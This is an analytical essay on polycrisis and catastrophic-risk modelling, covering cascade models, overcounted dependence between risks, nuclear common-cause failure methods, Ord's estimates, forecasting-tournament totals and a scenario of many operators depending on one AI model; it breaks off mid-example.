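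Researchers could test the hypothesis's claim that AI harms weaken society's ability to recover. If the claim is true, society should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size as the harms build up. Suppose hospitals needed 10 days to recover from a typical cyberattack in 2026, 14 days in 2028 and 20 days in 2030. This would support the hypothesis, while times of 10, 8 and 6 days would count against it. Researchers would also need to compare hospitals that use a lot of AI with those that use little, because staff shortages or ageing equipment could slow recovery too.

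Such a test could still miss a sudden collapse. In Watts's model, a network near the upper edge of the cascade window absorbs almost every shock, but a rare one spreads through nearly the whole network. Good recovery times would therefore be better evidence of resilience to ordinary shocks than to the kind that begins the MISTER scenario.

### What each hypothesis asks of governments

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI projects, strict rules for development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. She would combine the two, partly because separate frameworks for social harms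 and catastrophes can let harms build up unnoticed in the gaps between them.

The two approaches can conflict, because restricting advanced AI to a few organisations adds to the concentration of power that helps destabilise the world in the 2040 scenario. A network of sector regulators would avoid that concentration, but it might take months to compare its data, too long to stop an AI that could seize power in days.

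Many measures against accumulative risk would be worthwhile even if collapse were very unlikely, because they also prevent ordinary harm. If a government could prevent $2 billion of deepfake fraud with a $1 billion programme, it would not need the accumulative hypothesis to justify the spending. If the programme cost $3 billion, the decision would depend on how much it also reduced the risk of collapse, which nobody can yet measure.

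## Simulating several catastrophes together, and the part recovery plays

Few researchers have tried to calculate how much worse a collapse would be if several catastrophes struck together. Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, projected the world economy to 2075 under five disasters: runaway AI, a third world war, climate breakdown, the escape of engineered organisms, and a technology boom that ends in depression. In their model, the world would recover from any one of these within 25 years, but if three to five coincided and made one another modestly worse, it would be on a path towards extinction "based on economic decline alone". Most of the difference between these findings comes from the model's assumptions about recovery.

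### How the 2075 model works

Undheim and Ahmad began with written stories about the five futures and then looked for statistics to represent them. They considered 64 indicators and kept 19, mainly because data on the others were poor. The 19 include world GDP, trade, patents, population, armed conflicts, carbon dioxide in the air, the number of transistors on a chip and the share of adults who are obese. They measured how fast each indicator had grown in the past and extended the trend to 2075. World GDP, for example, grows by 3.5% a year.

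A disaster then changes these growth rates by 50% if the shock is large, 30% if it is medium and up to 10% if it is small. Most harmful shocks only slow growth. A large one would cut GDP growth from 3.5% to 1.75% a year, and after 25 years at that rate the economy would still be 54% larger than at the start. In the worst disasters, output also falls. Undheim and Ahmad modelled these cases on the Great Depression, assuming that the effects last about a decade and are most severe in the first five to seven years.

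| Scenario | Main shocks to growth | World output by 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| Boom and collapse | Large rise from 2030 to 2050, then a large fall that gradually eases | Probably recovers |
| Climate breakdown | Medium fall from 2040, with a large one in 2055 | Recovers |
| Runaway AI | Large rise from 2050, but large falls in the social indicators | Rises steeply |
| Escaped organisms | Large falls from 2040, except in technology and the economy | At or above the normal trend |
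| World war | Large falls in everything from 2055 | Barely back to its 2025 level |

Some of these results fit badly with the stories behind them. In the climate story, only 20% of the 2025 population is still alive by 2075, yet output recovers. In the war scenario, output falls to 80% below its 2025 level by 2070 and returns to the 2025 level five years later, which would take growth of about 38% a year. Undheim and Ahmad did not model deaths, and they recommend that later studies do so.

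In the AI scenario, an alliance of AI systems and wealthy people takes over the main institutions, and GDP soars. This shows a different limitation of economic models, which can't capture permanent disempowerment because people can lose power without output falling.

### What changes when disasters coincide

Undheim and Ahmad combined their scenarios in four ways: AI with escaped organisms; AI with climate breakdown; the boom and collapse with climate breakdown and a crisis of government; and a "monster scenario" containing every disaster. In each, they replaced slower growth with negative growth and allowed "minimal rebound" before 2075. For the monster scenario they also multiplied the damage by between 1.1 and 1.3, although the negative growth rates were already supposed to capture the effect of multiple crises.

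The first combination shows how much the change of rule matters. Runaway AI alone raises output, and escaped organisms alone leave it at or above its normal trend, but together they end in a steep decline. In the accompanying story, this happens because AI makes a laboratory leak spread out of control. The model does not calculate this effect, and Undheim and Ahmad say they did not try to trace the chains of cause and effect. All three smaller combinations end in decline without any multiplier.

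The number of disasters needed for a path towards extinction also varies with the assumptions. The paper gives three to five in its summary and two or more in its conclusion. When Undheim and Ahmad assumed that two simultaneous disasters simply do double the damage, severe effects did not begin until five to seven had accumulated. They note that even the monster scenario does not reach extinction. By a "path" they mean a steep decline like those of past civilizations.

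The model doesn't estimate how likely such coincidences are either. Undheim and Ahmad accept that extinction may still be extremely rare. In a survey from the same project, *Scenarios 2075*, 145 experts did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for extinction.

### A calculation with and without recovery

A hypothetical economy shows which assumption affects the result most. Suppose its output starts at 100% and a combined disaster makes it shrink by 3% a year. A multiplier of 1.3 raises the rate of decline to 3.9%. The decline could last 25 years, or it could last seven, the longest severe phase that Undheim and Ahmad took from the Great Depression, and be followed by growth of 3% a year.

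| Yearly decline | Output after 25 years of decline | Output after 7 years of decline and 18 of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47% | 138% |
| 3.9% (with the multiplier) | 37% | 129% |

The multiplier lowers the final figure by about 10 percentage points in either version, while removing the recovery lowers it by about 90 percentage points. Whether the multiplier should be 1.1 or 1.3 therefore matters less than whether the model includes recovery.

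The disaster did lasting harm even though output ends at 129% of its starting level, because 25 years of 3% growth without the disaster would have taken it to 209%. The speed of the recovery matters too, since growth of only 1% a year after the seven bad years would leave output at 91%.

Recovery is likely to be slower when disasters coincide, because governments may be too busy with one to prepare for the next and other countries may have no help to spare. Researchers could use historical data to estimate how much slower. One study that Undheim and Ahmad cite found that foreign investment took 4.5 years on average to recover after wars between 1970 and 2008, with a range of 1 to 19 years. Someone could check whether countries that also suffered a drought or a banking crisis were near the upper end of that range.

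### Smith and Drezner on absorbed shocks

Critics think polycrisis researchers generally pay too little attention to recovery. The economist Noah Smith (2023) argued in *Bank weakness is how our economy cools off*, written shortly after two American banks had failed, that bank weakness and the high inflation of the time partly cancelled each other out. Weak banks lend less, so people and companies spend less, and prices rise more slowly. In a stable system, he wrote, "the emergence of one problem makes another one easier to solve".

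The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis*, agrees that a more connected world could be vulnerable to a connected catastrophe, but he doubts that the powerful "negative" (meaning harmful) feedback behind many warnings exists. In an article that Resilience's *Is “Polycrisis” the Right Word for Our Times?* (2023) quotes at length, Drezner cites Smith's view that the world is "full of mechanisms that push back against shocks". His evidence is that the shortages of container ships and computer chips in 2021 had turned into gluts. Even Tooze concedes that familiar economic mechanisms "still have huge power".

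Supporters of the polycrisis idea reply that the past is a poor guide. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood argue in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* that global risks are becoming larger, growing faster and striking together more often. For example, they expect the planet to warm by 0.27°C per decade between 2010 and 2040, up from 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010, and warming makes outbreaks of animal diseases in humans more likely. This is evidence about how often shocks will come, not how well societies absorb them. But frequency matters for recovery, because a second disaster does more harm if it arrives before people have repaired the damage from the first.

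In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon (2023) gives a reason the absorbing mechanisms might fail. He compares the world to a field of genetically identical corn, where a blight passes easily from plant to plant and harms each one equally. Banks, software and food crops have similarly become more connected and more alike. He expects extreme weather to hit several of the world's main grain regions at once fairly soon, and recommends more variety in crops, software and financial products.

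Two other replies warn against treating past recoveries as automatic, because the mechanisms behind them can weaken. The Resilience essay draws on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that complex societies solve their problems by adding complexity, which works for a while but leaves them less able to withstand later shocks. Programmable Mutter's *When the polycrisis hits the omnishambles, what comes next?* points out that a capable government normally dampens shocks, and claims that the world's most important government is now making them worse.

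### Which cascades happened after 2022

Events since 2022 provide a rough test, because people feared many cascades that year.

| Shock | Feared result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supply shortages after the pandemic | Lasting high inflation | US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022 and fell to 3% a year later |
| Loss of Russian gas | Rationing across Europe | Prices soared, but Europe got through the winter without general rationing |
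| War in a major grain-exporting region | A worldwide food crisis | World food prices hit a record in March 2022 and fell by about a quarter by the end of 2023 |
| Sri Lanka's shortage of foreign currency | Default and political collapse | The country defaulted in May 2022, and protesters drove the president from office in July |
| Bank failures in March 2023 | A general banking crisis | A few more banks failed, but governments contained the panic |

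On the whole, these cases favour Smith and Drezner. The historian Harold James (2024) observed in July 2024 that political crises were everywhere "except in the economic data". But a collapse in one small country can be invisible in worldwide data, as Sri Lanka's case shows.

Much of the dampening in 2022 came from measures people took, and some of these moved the damage elsewhere. Central banks raised interest rates to slow inflation, which reduced the value of the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank owned and contributed to its failure. Europe replaced much of its Russian gas with liquefied gas and outbid poorer buyers such as Pakistan, which suffered power cuts. A map of 2022 therefore needs both the dampening links and the new stresses they created.

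This test is not systematic, because it relies on the fears people remember. In a fairer test, researchers would list possible cascades in advance, each with a deadline and a measurable result, and score all of them afterwards. Like this test, it would cover only moderate shocks, and absorbing a gas shortage is little evidence that the world could absorb a nuclear war.

### The bias of studying only shocks that spread

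Undheim and Ahmad support their emphasis on cascades with the falls of the Maya, the Roman Empire, the British Empire and Nazi Germany, each of which involved many factors. But all four are cases of collapse. Rome had earlier survived a combination of civil war, plague, invasion and inflation in the third century, and its western half lasted almost two hundred years longer. A study that leaves out cases of survival can't show whether several simultaneous crises usually bring a civilization down.

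Suppose 200 shocks strike economic systems. Ten spread, nine of them from tightly connected systems. A researcher who examines only those ten will probably blame tight connections. If 171 of the 190 absorbed shocks also struck tightly connected systems, a shock had a 5% chance of spreading in either kind of system, and connections made no difference. If only 76 of the 190 struck tightly connected systems, the chance was about 11% in those systems and 1% in the others. The ten shocks that spread are the same in both versions, so the researcher also needs records of the 190 that were absorbed and forgotten to tell which version is true.

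The blackout studies avoided this bias because the utility recorded every outage, including those that led to nothing. An AI equivalent would be a register of faults in widely used models, including those that users caught in time. Companies have little reason to publish the faults that were caught, while a fault that disrupts hospitals will be in the news.

People who trust in recovery have the opposite bias. Undheim and Ahmad say the world has historically recovered, but if humanity had ever suffered an unrecoverable collapse, there might be nobody left to record it.

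### Letting a model produce its own recovery

System dynamics lets a modeller simulate whether a society recovers instead of deciding it in advance. The modeller defines stocks, which are amounts that build up or run down, and flows, which add to or subtract from them. The flows depend on the stocks, so the model contains feedback loops, and a computer calculates the changes year by year. The best-known example is World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. It linked population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. When existing trends continued in the model, population and industry grew past what resources could support and then fell, but both levelled off in runs with early limits on growth.

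In a toy model, a country has 100 units of working infrastructure, such as power stations and roads. Each year 10% of the working units wear out. For every working unit, people can carry out 0.3 units of repairs a year, but the first 12 units of that effort go to food and emergency supplies. In a normal year they can therefore repair 18 units but need to repair only 10. Each disaster destroys 25 units.

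| Case | Units left after the last disaster | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One disaster | 75 | Full recovery in 6 years |
| Two disasters at once | 50 | Continued decline, with 4 units left after 25 years |
| Two disasters three years apart | 61 | Full recovery in 21 years |
| Two disasters at once, with 3 units of foreign repairs a year | 50 | Full recovery in 14 years |

Under the same rules, the country rebuilds if it has more than 60 units left and collapses if it has fewer, because wear then outpaces repairs and the losses compound. The model needs no interaction multiplier, because the second disaster does as much direct damage as the first. Timing also matters, since two disasters two years apart would leave 57 units and lead to collapse.

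Such a model could include AI through its effect on repairs. Suppose engineers come to rely on AI to plan their work and lose some of their own skill, so that when the AI fails they manage only 0.25 units of repairs for each working unit instead of 0.3. In a normal year they would need to repair only 10 units and could still repair 13 during a failure, so nobody would notice a problem. But the point of no return would rise from 60 units to 80, and a single disaster during an AI failure would then start a decline that lasted as long as the AI was unavailable. The accumulative hypothesis describes this kind of hidden weakening, and engineers could look for it by timing repairs with the AI switched off.

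Undheim and Ahmad suggest that later researchers may need system dynamics, which they decided against using mostly because the results would be hard to interpret. They also expect a larger simulation to show far worse effects, but that depends on which links a modeller includes, since more detail can add repairs and substitutes as well as new ways for damage to spread.

The toy model's main weakness is that its results are sensitive to the numbers chosen. If emergency needs took 9 units of effort instead of 12, the country would survive two simultaneous disasters. Nobody knows such numbers accurately for the whole world, and the Cascade Institute rejects system dynamics for global models partly because the method requires unrealistically precise estimates.

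The institute's own Polycrisis Core Model uses cross-impact scores instead. For the August 2025 version, one team set more than 1,800 scores for the influences among 11 systems in 2040. The scores for a state's influence on another system must add up to zero, so a state that favours war must also hinder some alternative to war. This prevents the team from adding only harmful influences.

Of about 4 million combinations, 11 are self-consistent. Nine are similar futures of poverty, violence and authoritarian rule, and a tenth, which the researchers call "Mad Max", is a general collapse. All ten are worse than today's world, while the eleventh is much better. When the researchers updated the remaining combinations step by step, more than 3 million ended in the nine similar futures, about half a million in Mad Max and about ten thousand in the good one.

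These counts are not probabilities. For example, four of the five states for conflict involve widespread violence or war, so most combinations start from a violent world. The model has no separate factor for AI. The closest is information technology, whose rollout can be limited, managed or unmanaged. The updating stops once it reaches Mad Max, because the conditions there sustain one another. Survivors might weaken those conditions over decades by rebuilding farms and power stations, but the scores describe only 2040 and do not change as people rebuild.

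## How dependence between risks is overcounted

Neither the 2075 model nor the Polycrisis Core Model estimates how likely a catastrophe is. An analyst who wants a probability usually combines separate estimates for AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Connections between these risks are often a reason to lower the total, but polycrisis thinking can easily lead the analyst to raise it.

### Joint risk and total risk

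Suppose a major war and a severe pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening this century. The chance of at least one of them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is needed because a century with both disasters counts towards both 10% figures. The total therefore depends on how often both happen in the same century.

| How the disasters are related | Both happen | Exactly one happens | At least one happens |
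|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| They are independent | 1% | 18% | 19% |
| The pandemic is 50% likely if there is a war | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| They always coincide | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Positive dependence raises the chance of two disasters in the same century and lowers the chance of at least one, as with the flatmates who shared a bus. The average number of disasters is 0.2 in every row.

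Dependence between two disasters raises the average death toll only if they kill more people together than they would separately. Suppose either disaster alone would kill 500 million people. If the deaths add up, the average is 100 million in every row. If the two together kill 30% more than the sum of their separate death tolls, the largest interaction multiplier in Undheim and Ahmad's model, the average is 103 million for independent disasters, 115 million in the third row and 130 million if they always coincide.

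Dependence has a larger effect on the chance of passing a threshold. If each disaster kills 500 million people, neither alone kills 10% of humanity, so a global catastrophe requires both. The risk of a global catastrophe then rises from 1% to 5% to 10% as dependence grows. If each disaster killed a billion people, either would be enough, and the same increase in dependence would lower the risk from 19% to 15% to 10%.

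### Estimates that already include the link

War spreads disease, so an analyst may want to raise the 10% estimate for a pandemic. This is right only if the estimate left out pandemics that a war sets off. If 10% is the overall chance, it is already an average of centuries with and without a war:

10% = 10% × 50% + 90% × 5.6%

Suppose war and a pandemic each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given century, and the chance of a pandemic is 50% in a century with a war. Half of the pandemic risk then comes from centuries with a war, and the chance of a pandemic in a century without one is only 5.6%. An analyst who mistakes the overall 10% for the chance without a war will calculate 10% × 50% + 90% × 10%, or 14%. A colleague who studies war may reason that pandemics weaken governments, and raise the estimate for war to 14% too. If someone then combines the two figures as if the risks were independent,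 the chance of at least one disaster comes out at 26% instead of the correct 15%.

If the 10% instead came from a specialist who looked only at peacetime outbreaks, then 14% is the right overall figure for a pandemic, and the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. Both cases start from 10%, so the analyst has to find out what the specialist assumed.

### A common cause that looks like a causal link

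Suppose there is a 20% chance that cooperation between the great powers breaks down. Three crises could follow: a war, a pandemic that spreads because governments hide data, and an AI accident after a rushed release. Each has a 40% chance if cooperation breaks down and a 5% chance if it does not, and none of the three affects the others. Each crisis then has an overall probability of

20% × 40% + 80% × 5% = 12%

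Suppose the AI accident happens. Of its 12% probability, 8 percentage points come from cases where cooperation has broken down, so the chance of a breakdown rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance of a war rises from 12% to 28%. The accident doesn't cause war in this example, though someone who saw only the rise from 12% to 28% might infer that it does. Preventing the accident would leave the chance of war at 12%. Keeping the great powers cooperating would lower the chance of each of the three crises to 5%.

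The error grows if the analyst puts both the stress and the false arrow in one model. Suppose they keep the 40% and 5% figures and also multiply the chance of war by 28/12 whenever an accident occurs. The chance of both an accident and a war then comes out at 8% instead of the true 3.4%, because the breakdown in cooperation raises the chance of war twice, once directly and once through the arrow.

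An analyst can tell the two explanations apart by holding the stress fixed. Among worlds where cooperation has broken down, war is 40% likely with or without an AI accident. If accidents caused wars, war would be more common after an accident even within that group. Making this comparison for real crises requires records of both the stress and the crises, and enough cases.

Ignoring the common cause also produces errors. Treating the three crises as independent overstates the chance of at least one (32% instead of the true 27%) and understates the chance of all three (0.17% instead of 1.3%).

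### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps and generators that a single flood or maintenance mistake could disable together. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's probability of failure, *q*, into a share β (beta) that comes from shared causes and a remainder that comes from the component's own faults. A shared cause disables every duplicate at once. For two components,

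P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each pump fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, both fail together 0.108% of the time, about 11 times as often as two independent pumps would. A third pump hardly helps, because the probability that all the pumps fail cannot drop below βq, or 0.1%, however many the plant installs. To go lower, engineers have to reduce β, for instance by buying pumps of different designs or putting them in separate rooms.

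Changing β does not change *q*. The 1% already includes the shared failures, so a pump does not become less reliable in the model just because it has something in common with another pump. An analyst who kept 1% for the pump's own faults and added shared failures on top would repeat the mistake in the war and pandemic example.

In the beta-factor model, a failure disables either one component or all of them. The alpha-factor model, which American regulators use, gives separate probabilities for two, three or more failing together. For a group of four emergency diesel generators, about 98.7% of failure events disable just one, 0.7% two, 0.5% three and 0.15% all four.

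Even with these tools, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some of its own models overcounted shared failures. According to its *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, developers had put the same generator into several overlapping groups to avoid underestimating shared failures, and each group added its own chance of a joint failure. Models of one plant with five generators used seven groups, which the new guidance reduces to one.

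Some models also assumed that generators at neighbouring reactors fail together as often as generators at the same reactor. The NRC examined 341 shared-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found only 10 that had affected similar equipment in two reactors at the same site. Until researchers produce better estimates, analysts are to multiply most cross-reactor figures by 0.1. In one example, this cuts the chance of losing all four generators, once one has failed, from 1.7 in 1,000 to 1.7 in 10,000.

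The correction is uncertain. The NRC expects some causes, such as ice blocking the water intakes, to affect neighbouring reactors almost as strongly as they affect a single reactor. Its models also leave out most failures shared between different systems, so they understate the risk from those failures.

No single value of β suits every case. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that the starting estimates for strainers, which filter the water intakes, are two to three times the general average, while those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% below it. Environmental causes also tend to disable several components at once more often than internal faults do. Shared-cause failures fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and are now so rare that researchers may need new methods to estimate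 them. There are no recorded AI catastrophes from which to estimate β, so an analyst has to treat it as a guess and try several values.

### When one catastrophe forestalls another

One catastrophe can also make another less likely. A nuclear war in 2040 that destroyed the world's chip factories would probably prevent an AI takeover in 2060. The Forum's survey of experts could not record such links, and maps whose arrows only show one risk worsening another leave them out too.

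Suppose a nuclear war and an AI takeover would each have a 50% chance of happening this century if the other were impossible, and whichever comes first prevents the other. Adding the two gives 100%, which is too high. If the dangers are otherwise unrelated, the chance that one of them happens is 75%, and if either is equally likely to come first, each has an actual chance of 37.5%. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the 37.5% risk of nuclear war but lower the total by only 25 percentage points, from 75% to 50%, because the chance of an AI takeover would rise to 50%. If each risk were 10% instead of 50%, the effect would be small. The total would be 19%, and removing one risk would lower it by 9 points.

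Smaller disasters can forestall larger ones by frightening people into taking precautions. This effect is hard to see, because accidents are also a sign of danger. As an illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI safeguards are weak. The probabilities are:

| | Chance of an accident | Chance of catastrophe without an accident | Chance of catastrophe after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 50% | 20% | 15% |
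| Strong safeguards | 10% | 2% | 1% |

In both rows an accident makes catastrophe less likely, because governments respond. But most accidents happen where safeguards are weak, so an analyst who doesn't know how strong the safeguards are would find a 12.7% chance of catastrophe after an accident and 8.4% without one. They might conclude that accidents make catastrophe more likely, and add a self-reinforcing link when the real link is dampening. Carlsmith and Soares's dispute about whether societies learn from warnings is partly about the size of this dampening effect.

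### How Toby Ord combines existential risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
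| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord's separate risk estimates add up to 19.0%, and combining them as if they were independent gives 17.8%. His total is one in six, or 16.7%. Since 17.8% is about 1 in 5.6, which also rounds to one in six, his total fits either independence or slight positive dependence.

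Ord thinks positive dependence between the risks is somewhat more likely than negative, because they have common causes and common solutions. A war between great powers might raise many of them, and a strong international institution might lower many. He regards this as mildly good news, since the total risk is smaller when the risks overlap. Overlap also makes removing a single risk less useful. Even if all the risks were independent, eliminating the AI risk would lower the total by 9.1 percentage points rather than 10, because another catastrophe would have happened anyway in some of the futures where AI would have caused one.

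Ord's table has no row for war between great powers. He calls it a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. He also discusses risk factors in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He judges that great-power war contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk, more than most of the dangers in the table. But the rows for AI, pandemics and the other dangers already include that risk, so adding a row for "great-power war: 1%" would count it twice. A row for "interactions between risks" would also double count, unless the other rows had left interactions out.

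These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Ord aims to show "the right order of magnitude", according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Lowering the AI figure from 10% to 5% would change the total by more than switching from adding the rows to treating them as independent would.

### Totals in the forecasting tournament

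The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a better test, because its organisers asked for the total as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them experts and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, which are given below. The last two sums are calculated from those estimates.

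| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Rows combined as if independent | 7.8% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked as its own question | 9.05% | 1% |

If the four rows covered every danger, the total could not exceed their sum, however the dangers depended on each other. But the total is about one percentage point higher than the sum for catastrophe, and more than twice the sum for extinction.

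A famine that follows a nuclear war could already count under nuclear weapons, so the gap isn't necessarily the extra risk from interacting crises. Some of it may come from dangers missing from the list. The pathogen estimates also come from a separate survey after the tournament, which not every participant answered.

The use of medians could explain the gap without any missing danger. Suppose three forecasters consider only AI and nuclear war:

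| | AI | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Forecaster 2 | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Forecaster 3 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The median total is three times the sum of the median risks, even though each forecaster's estimates are consistent. Adding up each person's estimates before taking the median fixes this, but it requires the individual answers.

The experts were more worried, with median estimates of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. AI specialists put the risks from AI alone at 12% and 3%. Subtracting the AI figures from the totals would not give the risk from everything else, because the totals also include the views of specialists in other fields.

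The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation between opinions does not show that the disasters themselves tend to coincide, but it does affect how someone who is unsure whom to believe should combine the risks. Suppose a pessimist gives each of two independent risks 20%, an optimist gives each 0%, and an analyst thinks both people are equally likely to be right. The analyst should give each risk 10%, with a 2% chance that both happen and an 18% chance that at least one does. Treating the two 10% risks as independent would give 1% and 19%. The figures differ because who is right affects both risks, just as a common cause would.

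The tournament also has an example of an estimate that already includes a link. Among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. Their median rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human labour across the economy) arrives by 2070. The comparison is rough, because the second question asked about extinction without naming a cause. Someone who now expects such AI well before 2070 has a reason to move from 0.225% towards 1%. Quadrupling the 1% because AI is advancing quickly would count that progress twice, since the forecasters gave the 1% on the assumption that such AI arrives by 2070.

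More recent work has not settled which totals to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the published version of the tournament study, reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate, so past accuracy gives little reason to prefer 9% or 20%.

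How organisers ask the question may affect the estimates more than any of this arithmetic. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among the tournament's participants.

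In October 2024, seven forecasters from Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances that various catastrophes would each cause more than a million direct deaths within a single year of the following ten. Counting only direct deaths makes the estimates less likely to overlap, because deaths from a famine caused by a war do not count towards the war's toll. It also leaves out much of the harm that polycrisis researchers care about. Samotsvety used the best available model for some risks and averaged the forecasters' judgements for others, so the estimates may rest on different assumptions about what else is going wrong in the world, and adding them up would hide those differences.

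### When assuming independence is worse

Analysts who assume that risks are independent undercount dependence, and for safeguards this error can be far larger than overcounting it. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If a disaster requires all ten to fail, its probability is 1 in 10 billion when the failures are independent, but 10% when the techniques always fail together, the same as with only one technique.

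Even a little dependence makes the reassuring figure of 1 in 10 billion far too low. With a β of only 1%, the beta-factor model gives about 0.1%, which is ten million times as high. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques across seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though they also differ in useful ways. One possible shared weakness is that making a system safe reduces its performance, which a company under pressure may be unwilling to accept.

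A less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different situations. For example, a company's present safeguard fails in 10% of dangerous situations, and the company can afford one more. Safeguard X fails in only 5%, but always where the present one also fails, so both would fail in 5% of dangerous situations. Safeguard Y fails in 20%, but independently of the present one, so both would fail in only 2%.

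If any one of several risks is enough to cause a catastrophe, adding up *n* risks can overstate the total by a factor of *n* at most, because the total is at least as large as the largest single risk. Ten risks of 10% have a total of 65% if they are independent and 10% if they always coincide, so assuming independence could overstate the total 6.5 times. If a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, assuming independence can understate the risk, and there is no such limit. In Dung and Mai's example, the understatement is a billionfold.

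Missing dependence is therefore the main concern when several protections stand between a hazard and a disaster, or when only a combination of crises could kill enough people to count as a global catastrophe. Overcounting is the greater danger when one crisis could kill that many people by itself, or when an analyst adds an interaction multiplier to a model whose arrows or conditional probabilities already include the dependence.

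### Checks an analyst can run

1. Write down what each estimate assumes about the other risks. If a specialist gave a 10% chance of a pandemic, ask whether that includes pandemics caused by war. If nobody knows, calculate the total both ways and report the range.
2. Check the limits. The chance that two disasters both happen cannot exceed the smaller of their probabilities. The chance of at least one must lie between the largest single risk and the sum of them all. If a total falls outside this range, as in the tournament, look for missing dangers or an effect of averaging before blaming interaction.
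3. Ask for the dependence in both directions. Suppose an expert gives A a 10% chance and B a 20% chance, and says B is 50% likely if A happens. Both then happen 5% of the time, so A must be 25% likely if B happens. If the expert answers 60%, both would happen 12% of the time, which is more often than A happens at all.
4. For every arrow from A to B, ask whether B would become less likely if someone prevented A and changed nothing else. If the answer is no, replace the arrow with a common cause.
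5. Include each link once. If the model already has an arrow from war to famine, set the interaction multiplier to 1 and see how much the result changes. Keep a higher multiplier only for a harm that no arrow covers, and name that harm.
6. For each pair of risks, look for a way in which one could make the other less likely, such as tighter rules after an accident or a recession that slows AI development. Give it a number, even if the number is zero.
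7. Add up deaths in a way that counts each person once. Two disasters that each kill 60% of humanity cannot kill 120%. If they strike people independently, together they kill 84%.
8. Run the calculation with a β of 0%, 10% and 100%. If the same policy comes out best each time, nobody needs to settle how dependent the risks are. If the best policy changes, the value of β at which it changes tells researchers how precisely they need to measure the dependence.

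## One AI failure scenario analysed both ways

Ten operators, a mix of banks, utilities and hospitals, rely on the same AI model. Each operator has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure that interrupts its services. These figures are invented, and both the single-chain analysis and the systemic model start from them.

### A chain for one operator

Suppose that in a given year there is a 20% chance that the model makes a dangerous error at one hospital, a 50% chance that the staff miss it, and a 20% chance that the hospital then has no working fallback. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that all three happen.

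An analyst who wants to cover all ten operators also has to decide how their failures are related. The expected number of failures is 10 × 2%, or 0.2 a year, whatever the relationship. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* operators fail in the same year is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10 − k)

C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* operators out of ten, which is 252 for five operators. The chance of exactly five failures is therefore 252 × 0.02^5 × 0.98^5, or 7.3 in 10 million. Six or more failures add very little, so the chance of at least five is 7.4 in 10 million, or about one year in 1.3 million.

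### A fault that reaches all ten

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the supplier releases a faulty update, and that in such a year each operator fails with probability 80%. To keep every operator's total at 2%, the chance of failure in other years has to be 1.21%:

1% × 80% + 99% × 1.21% = 2%

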